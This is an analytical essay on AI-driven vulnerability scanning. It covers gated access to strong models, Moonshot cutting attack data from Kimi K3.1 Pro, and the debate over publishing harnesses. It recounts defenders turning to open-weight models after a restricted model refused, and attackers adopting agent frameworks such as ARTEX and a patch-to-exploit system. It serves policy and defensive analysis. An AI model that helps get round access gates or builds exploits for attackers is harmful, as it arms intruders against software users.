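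Hosted scanning still reveals sensitive information, because a good report shows where a program is weak. Claude Security is for code the customer owns, though Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement how it checks ownership. If someone scanned a copy of a library that thousands of other programs use, the findings would apply to those programs too.

OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October, offers free, regular scans to open-source projects. Maintainers apply by asking Anthropic to add their project to its list. Anthropic looks for established projects that are important to infrastructure or users' security, especially those that handle untrusted input. It considers a project's age, how often it changes and how many other projects depend on it. New projects don't usually qualify, and neither do most forks, which are separate versions built from an existing project's code.

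OSS Scanner adds to the scanning Anthropic already does without requiring an application. That existing scanning had led to disclosures in 281 open-source projects by 22 May and 680 by 2 November. The projects' maintainers received reports from a restricted model without having access to it.

### Removing attack material from training

Filters and identity checks don't work for an open-weight model, because its users can run it on their own machines. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, therefore tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of cyberattacks before releasing it. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, reports that Moonshot removed security-related data from the model's training text and from the environments where it practised tasks by trial and error.

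To measure the effect, Moonshot also tested a version trained without these cuts. Both versions had to exploit real software flaws in Moonshot's in-house test. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
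| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, from July | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, and is still far better at attacks. Much of this ability probably comes from ordinary coding skill, since a model that can read code, run tests and correct its mistakes can use the same skills to develop an exploit.

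Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing weights that would raise the limit of what open models can do in security. By its own figures, the cuts put Kimi K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's model instead of just above it. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch, but points out that nobody outside the company could check the figures before it published the weights.

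Other developers can also use those weights to modify the model, and they could train it further on some of the missing material. Moonshot can't prevent this or recall copies of the weights.

### How a public harness meets the gates

A single run of a harness may include tasks that fall under different levels of restriction. For the address-book importer, a public model would probably read the parser, notice the missing length check and suggest a patch, since Anthropic says its general-access models can review code and fix known issues. A request to build the malformed file and prove the crash is more likely to trigger a filter, and Defense Access covers this kind of validation. If the agent then used the 8 extra bytes to take control of the importer, the team would need Red Team Access.

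Gates therefore interfere most with verification. This may explain why Vercel reported that refusals weren't a problem for deepsec, whose prompts tell agents to read code but not run it. A harness also needs to recognize refusals. Otherwise it might record a blocked search as one that found no bugs, the same mistake Cloudflare's orchestrator made with error messages.

Even an approved team can be blocked because of how its harness connects to the model. At Anthropic, an administrator must assign the approval to a workspace other than the default one. At OpenAI, the harness may have to request the relaxed safeguards. For one recent model, GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies the standard safeguards to any request that omits the setting for this, even from an approved account. A harness written before the setting existed would need a small change.

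Access keys can cause similar trouble, because many programs read a long-lived key from a settings file and Anthropic will stop accepting such keys for Defense Access on 15 December. A proxy that holds the key for the harness would need to obtain temporary credentials instead.

A consultancy that scans clients' code needs further approval, because Anthropic's tiers cover only an organisation's own systems and independent bug research. Once approved, the consultancy may give clients reports that its staff have reviewed, but the clients can't use the model themselves.

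Access to some harness code is also restricted. Anthropic made its reference harness public in May, but it offers the tools it built for Glasswing partners only to trusted security teams that ask for them.

A team that can't get approval can connect a public harness to an open-weight model. GLM-5.3, for example, found more flaws than any other model in Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison. Kimi K3 has safeguards, but they didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits and attack a simulated network when British and American government testers asked it to. Restricting access to the strongest models therefore does little to keep anyone from scanning code. It matters more for work that open models still do badly, such as turning a difficult bug into a complete exploit.

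### How long a gate holds

Restricting access to one model is much less effective when people can get similar abilities elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

The best public evidence on open models comes from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models on two tests. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards. In the first test, ExploitBench, each model worked on 41 known flaws in V8. The second was a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish.

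| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in V8 turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 compared better on popular benchmarks, where it came near the leading models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that it still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In October, Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. A good coding score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model builds exploits.

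The government tests cover only a few tasks, and the simulated network had no defenders, so they don't predict how the models would do against a well-protected company. The tests also date from July. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on Moonshot's own exploit test, and the gap on security tasks has probably narrowed. Moonshot says its model is still behind the best closed models, which have also improved.

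AISI put the delay for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Mythos Preview followed this pattern, open models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026, but none of these tests shows whether they did. The delay also depends on the task, since Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models took only months to match the autonomy of earlier systems in finding and validating bugs.

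Defenders have to use the delay of four to seven months to fix the vulnerabilities they find. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, most of the open-source vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed still had no known patch. The delay is therefore short for open-source software, though it may be enough for a company that can patch its own systems in weeks.

### Who is left out

Small open-source projects may receive AI-generated reports that they don't have the people to handle. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) found in March that poor reports were mostly going to the best-known projects, but that maintainers of smaller ones feared they would be next. OSS Scanner doesn't help many of these projects, because it favours important, established software whose maintainers can already keep up with serious reports.

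AI developers offer open-source maintainers some money and computing credits. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic donated $2.5 million to the security groups Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The Atlantic Council describes another $12.5 million in grants from seven AI and technology companies to help maintainers check and fix the vulnerability reports they receive. Anthropic's newer fund is larger, at $35 million, but it consists of credits for using Claude, which can pay for a model to write a patch but not directly for a volunteer's time to review it. The fund begins with a few large grants to organisations that help maintainers.

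Independent researchers have more options than they did in April, but at Anthropic they can't get more than Defense Access, however experienced they are. An independent researcher who develops exploits would have to join an approved organisation or apply to OpenAI, which accepts individuals for Daybreak Red. New companies may also struggle, because a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. These rules make fraud harder, but they also favour people who already have a formal place in the industry.

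Access can depend on nationality as well as skill. The White House directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including American customers. It later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations after the government approved. A foreign company could therefore meet all of Anthropic's own requirements and still lose access.

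China may also restrict this technology. InternetUA reports that in October the government proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to generate malware, and limiting tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Depending on the final wording, the limits could apply to harnesses as well as models. A researcher abroad who relies on Chinese open-weight models because American companies won't approve their work could keep using the copies they've already downloaded, but might not get the next version.

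## Should the loops be published openly?

A vulnerability-finding harness is dual-use, meaning it can help people fix a program or attack it. If the owner of the address-book importer runs the loop, it ends in a patch. An attacker can run the same steps but stop after verification, keeping a test file that crashes the importer and a report identifying the faulty line. Google's Mantis also has a stage that combines confirmed flaws into longer chains. An owner needs this stage to see when two minor bugs add up to a serious one, and an attacker would want it for the same reason.

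The software's owner has design documents, a realistic test environment and colleagues who can answer the agent's questions, while an outsider may have only the compiled program. For open-source software, though, both start from the same code.

### What a developer can publish

People who argue about openness may be talking about any of five things.

| Item | What an owner gains | What an attacker gains | Example |
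|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A design to follow | The same design, with the building still to do | Cloudflare's articles |
| Prompts | Tested instructions for an agent | The same instructions, which are easy to edit | Cloudflare's security-audit skill |
| Running code | Less engineering | Less engineering, which matters most to people who can't do it | Visa's VVAH, Vercel's deepsec |
| Model weights | Private scans without a provider's filters | The same, with no provider watching | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 |
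| Findings | A warning to update | A place to look, until everyone has the fix | Security advisories, public patches |

Publishing a harness, opening access to a model, and disclosing a bug are separate decisions. Anthropic, for example, publishes a reference harness but restricts its strongest models and withholds details of unpatched bugs. The risk from a published bug ends once everyone has installed the fix, but the risk from a published harness can grow as people connect it to better models.

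### The case for openness

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that attackers will build these systems anyway, so open models and tools give ordinary defenders abilities that would otherwise belong to a few rich organisations. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But figures from June support the argument. Anthropic then had about 200 approved partners and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools.

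Those who favour restriction can reply that a public release also reaches attackers, and that many defenders lack the time to use what they find. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), he says the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About three quarters contained something worth looking at, but dealing with the reports took a huge amount of his time. Wider use of harnesses would probably make such months more common. In its guide, Google tells Mantis users not to send unverified reports to maintainers in bulk, but it can't enforce this.

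Another argument for openness is that secrecy wouldn't last. Taneja and Kumaraswamy, who run technology and security at Visa, expect these abilities to become broadly accessible because other models are quickly catching up with Mythos. Hugging Face attributes Mythos's results to the whole system, including the software around the model, and thinks smaller models in well-designed systems might do similar work more cheaply.

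Cloudflare's experience gives a rough idea of how long secrecy would delay a skilled team. Its engineers took about six weeks to turn a 450-line prompt file into a harness that scans 128 repositories. They describe this work as mostly mechanical. They gave each phase of the prompt file its own agent, then added a database and a program to coordinate the agents. They say the real value is in the prompts. Cloudflare published the prompt file in June but held back the harness, which was easier to rebuild.

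Six weeks is too high an estimate for some attackers. Someone interested in a single program doesn't need to scan 128 repositories. Cloudflare says a minimal harness needs only recon, hunting and validation, with a database to record the results. Niels Provos built a harness that found new bugs with ordinary models. A newcomer can also read the published designs and have a coding agent write much of the code.

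But Cloudflare's engineers knew their own systems, had early access to Mythos Preview and could recognize a real bug. A team that couldn't recognize one wouldn't know whether a prompt change had improved the results. Six weeks is therefore a poor guide to how long an unskilled group would need, and some groups might never manage it. Keeping a harness secret could still stop these groups from having one, even if it hardly slows experts.

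Public code also lets people check what they are running. Visa wants security teams to inspect its harness, adapt it and contribute improvements. Hugging Face argues that a person can't properly supervise an agent without seeing what it did and why, which is easier when the parts are open. This matters a lot for software that reads a company's private code and runs dangerous tests.

Attackers can also inspect published prompts and code, perhaps to learn which bugs the prompts neglect or how to write a comment that misleads the agents. Software owners can make this harder by adapting the prompts to their own software, which Google recommends anyway. The benefits of inspection are a good reason to publish prompts and code, but a weaker reason to publish model weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers as they would read a program.

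### One bug against many

The oldest argument for restriction is that an attacker needs only one usable bug, while a defender has to fix them all. Suppose the importer has ten bugs and its owner finds and fixes nine. An attacker using a different model might find the tenth, since each model finds a somewhat different set of bugs.

Anthropic cited the imbalance between attackers and defenders as one reason for withholding Mythos Preview. According to Fortune (2026), the company warned in an accidentally released draft announcement of coming models that could exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". It planned to offer models of this class widely once it had new safeguards.

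Visa's experience suggests that one bug is often not enough for an attack to succeed. When Visa tested its own systems with Mythos, the model flagged some findings as critical, but Visa says its other defences, such as dividing the network into segments, would have stopped an attacker from using them. Visa is not typical, though, because it protects a global payment network. A small charity that runs the importer on a rented server may have no other defences.

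Owners also have an advantage over attackers because they can scan a program before they release it. Each correct fix takes that bug away from every attacker, so if defenders find bugs faster than programmers add new ones, attackers should eventually have fewer to exploit. The danger is greatest before the fixes reach users, and open-source projects in particular have been slow to release them.

### Public fixes as clues

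Anil Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, argues that this period can now be dangerous from its first few minutes. Madhavapeddy is a computer scientist at Cambridge who maintains software written in the OCaml language. In August, he received a private report of a bug that Claude Fable had found in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software. The bug was a path traversal, in which a specially written web address makes a server return files from outside the folder it is meant to share.

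Before studying the bug in detail, Madhavapeddy asked his own agent to look for problems of this kind. Fable refused because he didn't have approved access. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, ran the search and found several related problems. His agent also wrote an exploit and tried it on his own server in less than a minute. He then posted a fix publicly for other developers to review, a process that normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack.

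Madhavapeddy concludes that embargoes, which keep a bug private while developers prepare a fix, no longer work well. An embargo is meant to protect users by keeping the details secret, but an agent may need only a rough idea of where to look, which it could get from a question on a mailing list or an odd change to the code.

The most convincing part of this account is what Madhavapeddy's own agent did, although he knew the library well and knew where to point it. The ten minutes are harder to interpret because automated scanners try path traversal on websites all the time. The requests may have been a coincidence, even though he says they matched the pattern of the bug.

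He also cites a figure showing that attackers now exploit a vulnerability, on average, seven days before its patch appears, compared with about 63 days after in 2018 and 2019. This shows that defenders have less time, but not that fixes give bugs away, because an attack that starts before the fix is public can't have come from it. He mentions a more relevant experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87 percent) when it had their public descriptions and only 1 (7 percent) when it didn't. The test was small and the model is now very old, but the difference is large.

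In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a newer report for the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so restrictions on Mythos would not have prevented this.

Attackers have also started using AI agents to turn patches into exploits. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent that Google's threat researchers found on an exposed server. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each announced patch, drafts an exploit for the likely flaw and runs it without waiting for a person. The server also held data taken from victims. Two months earlier, the same researchers had said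 they had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. They think attackers may find it more efficient to target recently patched bugs than to look for unknown ones, because a patch leaves much less code to search.

Riley also reports how quickly this can happen. In late August, attackers were already exploiting two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Three days after that, a campaign that probably relied on models began hitting hundreds of organisations.

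This is mainly a problem with publishing findings. An attacker can turn a fix into an exploit with just the changed code, a capable model and a simple loop, so withholding Mantis or VVAH would do little to stop attackers. Open-source projects can prepare and test a fix privately, but releasing it makes the changed code public, and users then need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

Security engineers disagree about whether even that short period of privacy is worthwhile. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues for refusing embargoes on bugs found by language models. Several groups using such models had reported the same issue while the first report was still under embargo, and nobody could know who else had found it and kept quiet. Stanley (2026) had recorded an opposing view a few weeks earlier. On that view, public models are so slow and expensive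 that saying anyone could find the same bug with one is like saying anyone can find any bug given enough time and money.

Stanley's point about cost is getting weaker. Provos paid about $30 to $150 per investigation, which a criminal group could easily afford. But a cheap scan doesn't always find the bug, so an embargo may still protect users sometimes. Even Stanley tells colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

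### What attackers have done with published agents

Attackers have misused published security agents. The cases documented here involve penetration-testing frameworks, which look for ways into running systems, while the harnesses from Google, Visa and Cloudflare mainly search source code and help repair it.

The best-known case is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 put on GitHub in July 2026. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, describes how an operator gives it a target and an objective, a planning agent divides the work, and other agents carry it out with ordinary security tools. The developer designed ARTEX for authorized tests, but criminals and other intruders were using it within weeks. Talos thinks the open release and the many copies "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups. ARTEX also works with various models, so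 no single AI company can stop it by refusing requests.

myITforum's *ARTEX Explained* (2026), from a community website for IT workers, gives further details that need more confirmation. It links ARTEX to breaches at South Korean financial institutions that exposed information on about 67,000 people. It also reports that the developer withdrew the code on 8 October, by which time other people had made copies that are still available. If this is right, the withdrawal came too late to have much effect.

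CyberStrikeAI is an earlier example, which its developer published in November 2025. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one belonged to a suspected Russian-speaking attacker who was scanning for vulnerable Fortinet FortiGate security devices. Legitimate testers could have been using some of the other 20, and could also be running some of the more than 700 installations of another framework, PentAGI, that Cisco Talos found on the internet. But Google caught one attacker using a modified PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia, and another using a framework called CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector.

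By 30 October, such intrusions were common enough that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on defending against them. None of this shows how many of the attacks would have happened without the public tools. A criminal who used ARTEX in August might otherwise have used PentAGI or attacked more slowly by hand. Riley also reports that agents running without restrictions currently leave a conspicuous trail, which makes them easier for defenders to detect.

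These cases are strong evidence that attackers quickly adopt ready-made attack frameworks, but much weaker evidence about harnesses for finding and patching bugs. An attacker who wanted to use VVAH would need the target's source code and would have to turn a crash on a test machine into an attack on a real system. But this kind of misuse would be harder to notice, because the attacker could scan a copy of the code on their own machine and the victim would see only the eventual attack. Google learned about exploit_agent from a server that its operator had left exposed. A shortage of reports about misused harnesses would therefore be weak evidence that misuse is rare.

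### An invented example of uplift

Cisco Talos and Team Cymru both warn that agentic tools reduce the skill an attacker needs. Uplift is what a tool lets someone do that they couldn't do without it, so any estimate of it has to account for what each attacker could already do.

Suppose two attackers spend a year looking for flaws they can turn into working attacks. All the figures below are invented except the six-week figure, which comes from Cloudflare.

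| | Skilled attacker | Unskilled attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build a private harness | 6 weeks | Can't build one |
| Usable flaws in a year without a public harness | 46 | 1, with other tools |
| Time to set up a public harness | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Usable flaws per week once it runs | 1 | 1 in 8 weeks |
| Usable flaws in a year with a public harness | 51 | 6 |
| Uplift | 5 more, or 11% | 5 more, or 500% |

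The skilled attacker gains only the five weeks saved on building. The unskilled attacker gains a harness that would otherwise have been out of reach, but wastes most of its findings because they need further work. Each ends up with five more usable flaws. If there are 20 skilled attackers and 500 unskilled ones, the public harness adds 100 flaws for the first group and 2,500 for the second. (Some of these would be duplicates.)

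The result depends heavily on the model. If the unskilled attacker can get only a weak model that produces one usable flaw in the 48 weeks after setup, the public harness provides no uplift. With a model that can finish an attack without help and produces one usable flaw a week, the same attacker would find 48 in the year, almost as many as the expert. A harness that seems harmless at its release could therefore become dangerous a year later if attackers can get a stronger model, even if its code hasn't changed.

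The same reasoning applies to owners. A small company's only programmer probably can't build a harness either, so public code may help that programmer far more than it helps Google. But the extra bugs that owners find don't simply offset the ones attackers find, because a fix protects people only if it is correct, users install it, and it removes a bug that somebody would have exploited.

### Earlier security tools

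Security researchers have had this argument many times. In 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked networks for known weaknesses, despite warnings that it would set off a wave of break-ins. No such wave clearly followed. Metasploit, a public collection of working exploits that H. D. Moore started in 2003, became a standard tool for both penetration testers and criminals. The new frameworks also include older public tools. Cisco Talos reports that AI agents use the free scanners nmap and nuclei in automated attacks.

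These precedents suggest that a tool can be useful to attackers and still be worth publishing, since few administrators would want to work without a network scanner. But SATAN and Metasploit mostly target flaws that somebody has already described, so an administrator who installs every update is reasonably safe from them. A harness looks for flaws that nobody knows about, so there may be no update to install.

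Fuzzers are a closer comparison because they also find unknown bugs. Google has published fuzzing tools for years, and open-source projects have used them to find and fix many flaws. But a fuzzer usually needs an engineer to write fuzz targets and work out what each crash means. An agent can do much of both jobs, so public fuzzers probably gave unskilled attackers less help than a public harness with a strong model would.

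All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge published their systems, but few other people could run them, so the release probably did little to help attackers. For some time it did little to help defenders either. The harnesses of 2026 are much easier to install, which makes them more useful to both attackers and defenders.

### Between open and closed

Developers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Four compromises are already in use or would be easy to adopt.

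**An open harness with a gated model.** Anthropic takes this approach in *Defend at the pace threats now demand*, offering its open-source reference tools to all security teams but reserving the restricted model for organisations whose software the world depends on. The invented example shows why this could work, since a harness gives an unskilled attacker little without a model that can complete the attack. Lee's Firefox result shows the limit of this approach, because an attacker can connect the public harness to GLM-5.3, which can already exploit some recently fixed Firefox vulnerabilities.

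Access restrictions can also block legitimate users. Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy examine software that he maintains. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* describes a similar case, in which restrictions on Anthropic's model blocked Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion, so the team used the open-weight GLM 5.2 instead. Hugging Face pointed out that the attacker faced no such restrictions. Faster identity checks would have helped in both cases, but a company under attack can't wait two days for approval.

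**Delayed release.** A developer could use its harness privately, fix what it finds and then publish the code. Cloudflare has done something like this, although it didn't present the delay as a safety measure. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to fix bugs. Six weeks would be enough for Cloudflare, which gets its less urgent fixes into production in 15 to 20 days. It would do little for open-source software, where most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic has disclosed since the spring still have no known patch. The longer the delay, the less it would affect skilled attackers, who could build their own harness in the meantime, but a much longer one might still hold back unskilled attackers.

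**Safe defaults**, such as Mantis's approval prompts and its instructions to test exploits without a network, prevent accidents and may spare maintainers some bad reports. They don't stop an attacker, who can easily delete the instructions Google wrote.

Leaving out the stage that combines bugs into a longer attack would be a little more effective. The public harness could still prove that a bug exists and write the patch. Most software owners would lose little, because they should fix the individual bugs anyway. They would sometimes underestimate how urgent a fix was, though. A skilled attacker could add the missing stage, but an unskilled one might not know how.

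**Hosted scanning.** Anthropic's Claude Security and OSS Scanner give users findings but don't let them direct the agents. This is the most restrictive of the four compromises, and probably the best way to help small projects with no security staff. Anthropic can also improve or withdraw the harness without leaving old copies in circulation.

In return, users have to trust the company with their code and can't inspect how it reached its conclusions. Some users can't accept this. Hugging Face's logs contained stolen passwords, and the team didn't have to send them to anyone else because GLM 5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own computers. A bank or a hospital might want the same protection for its source code, and would need a harness and a model it can run itself.
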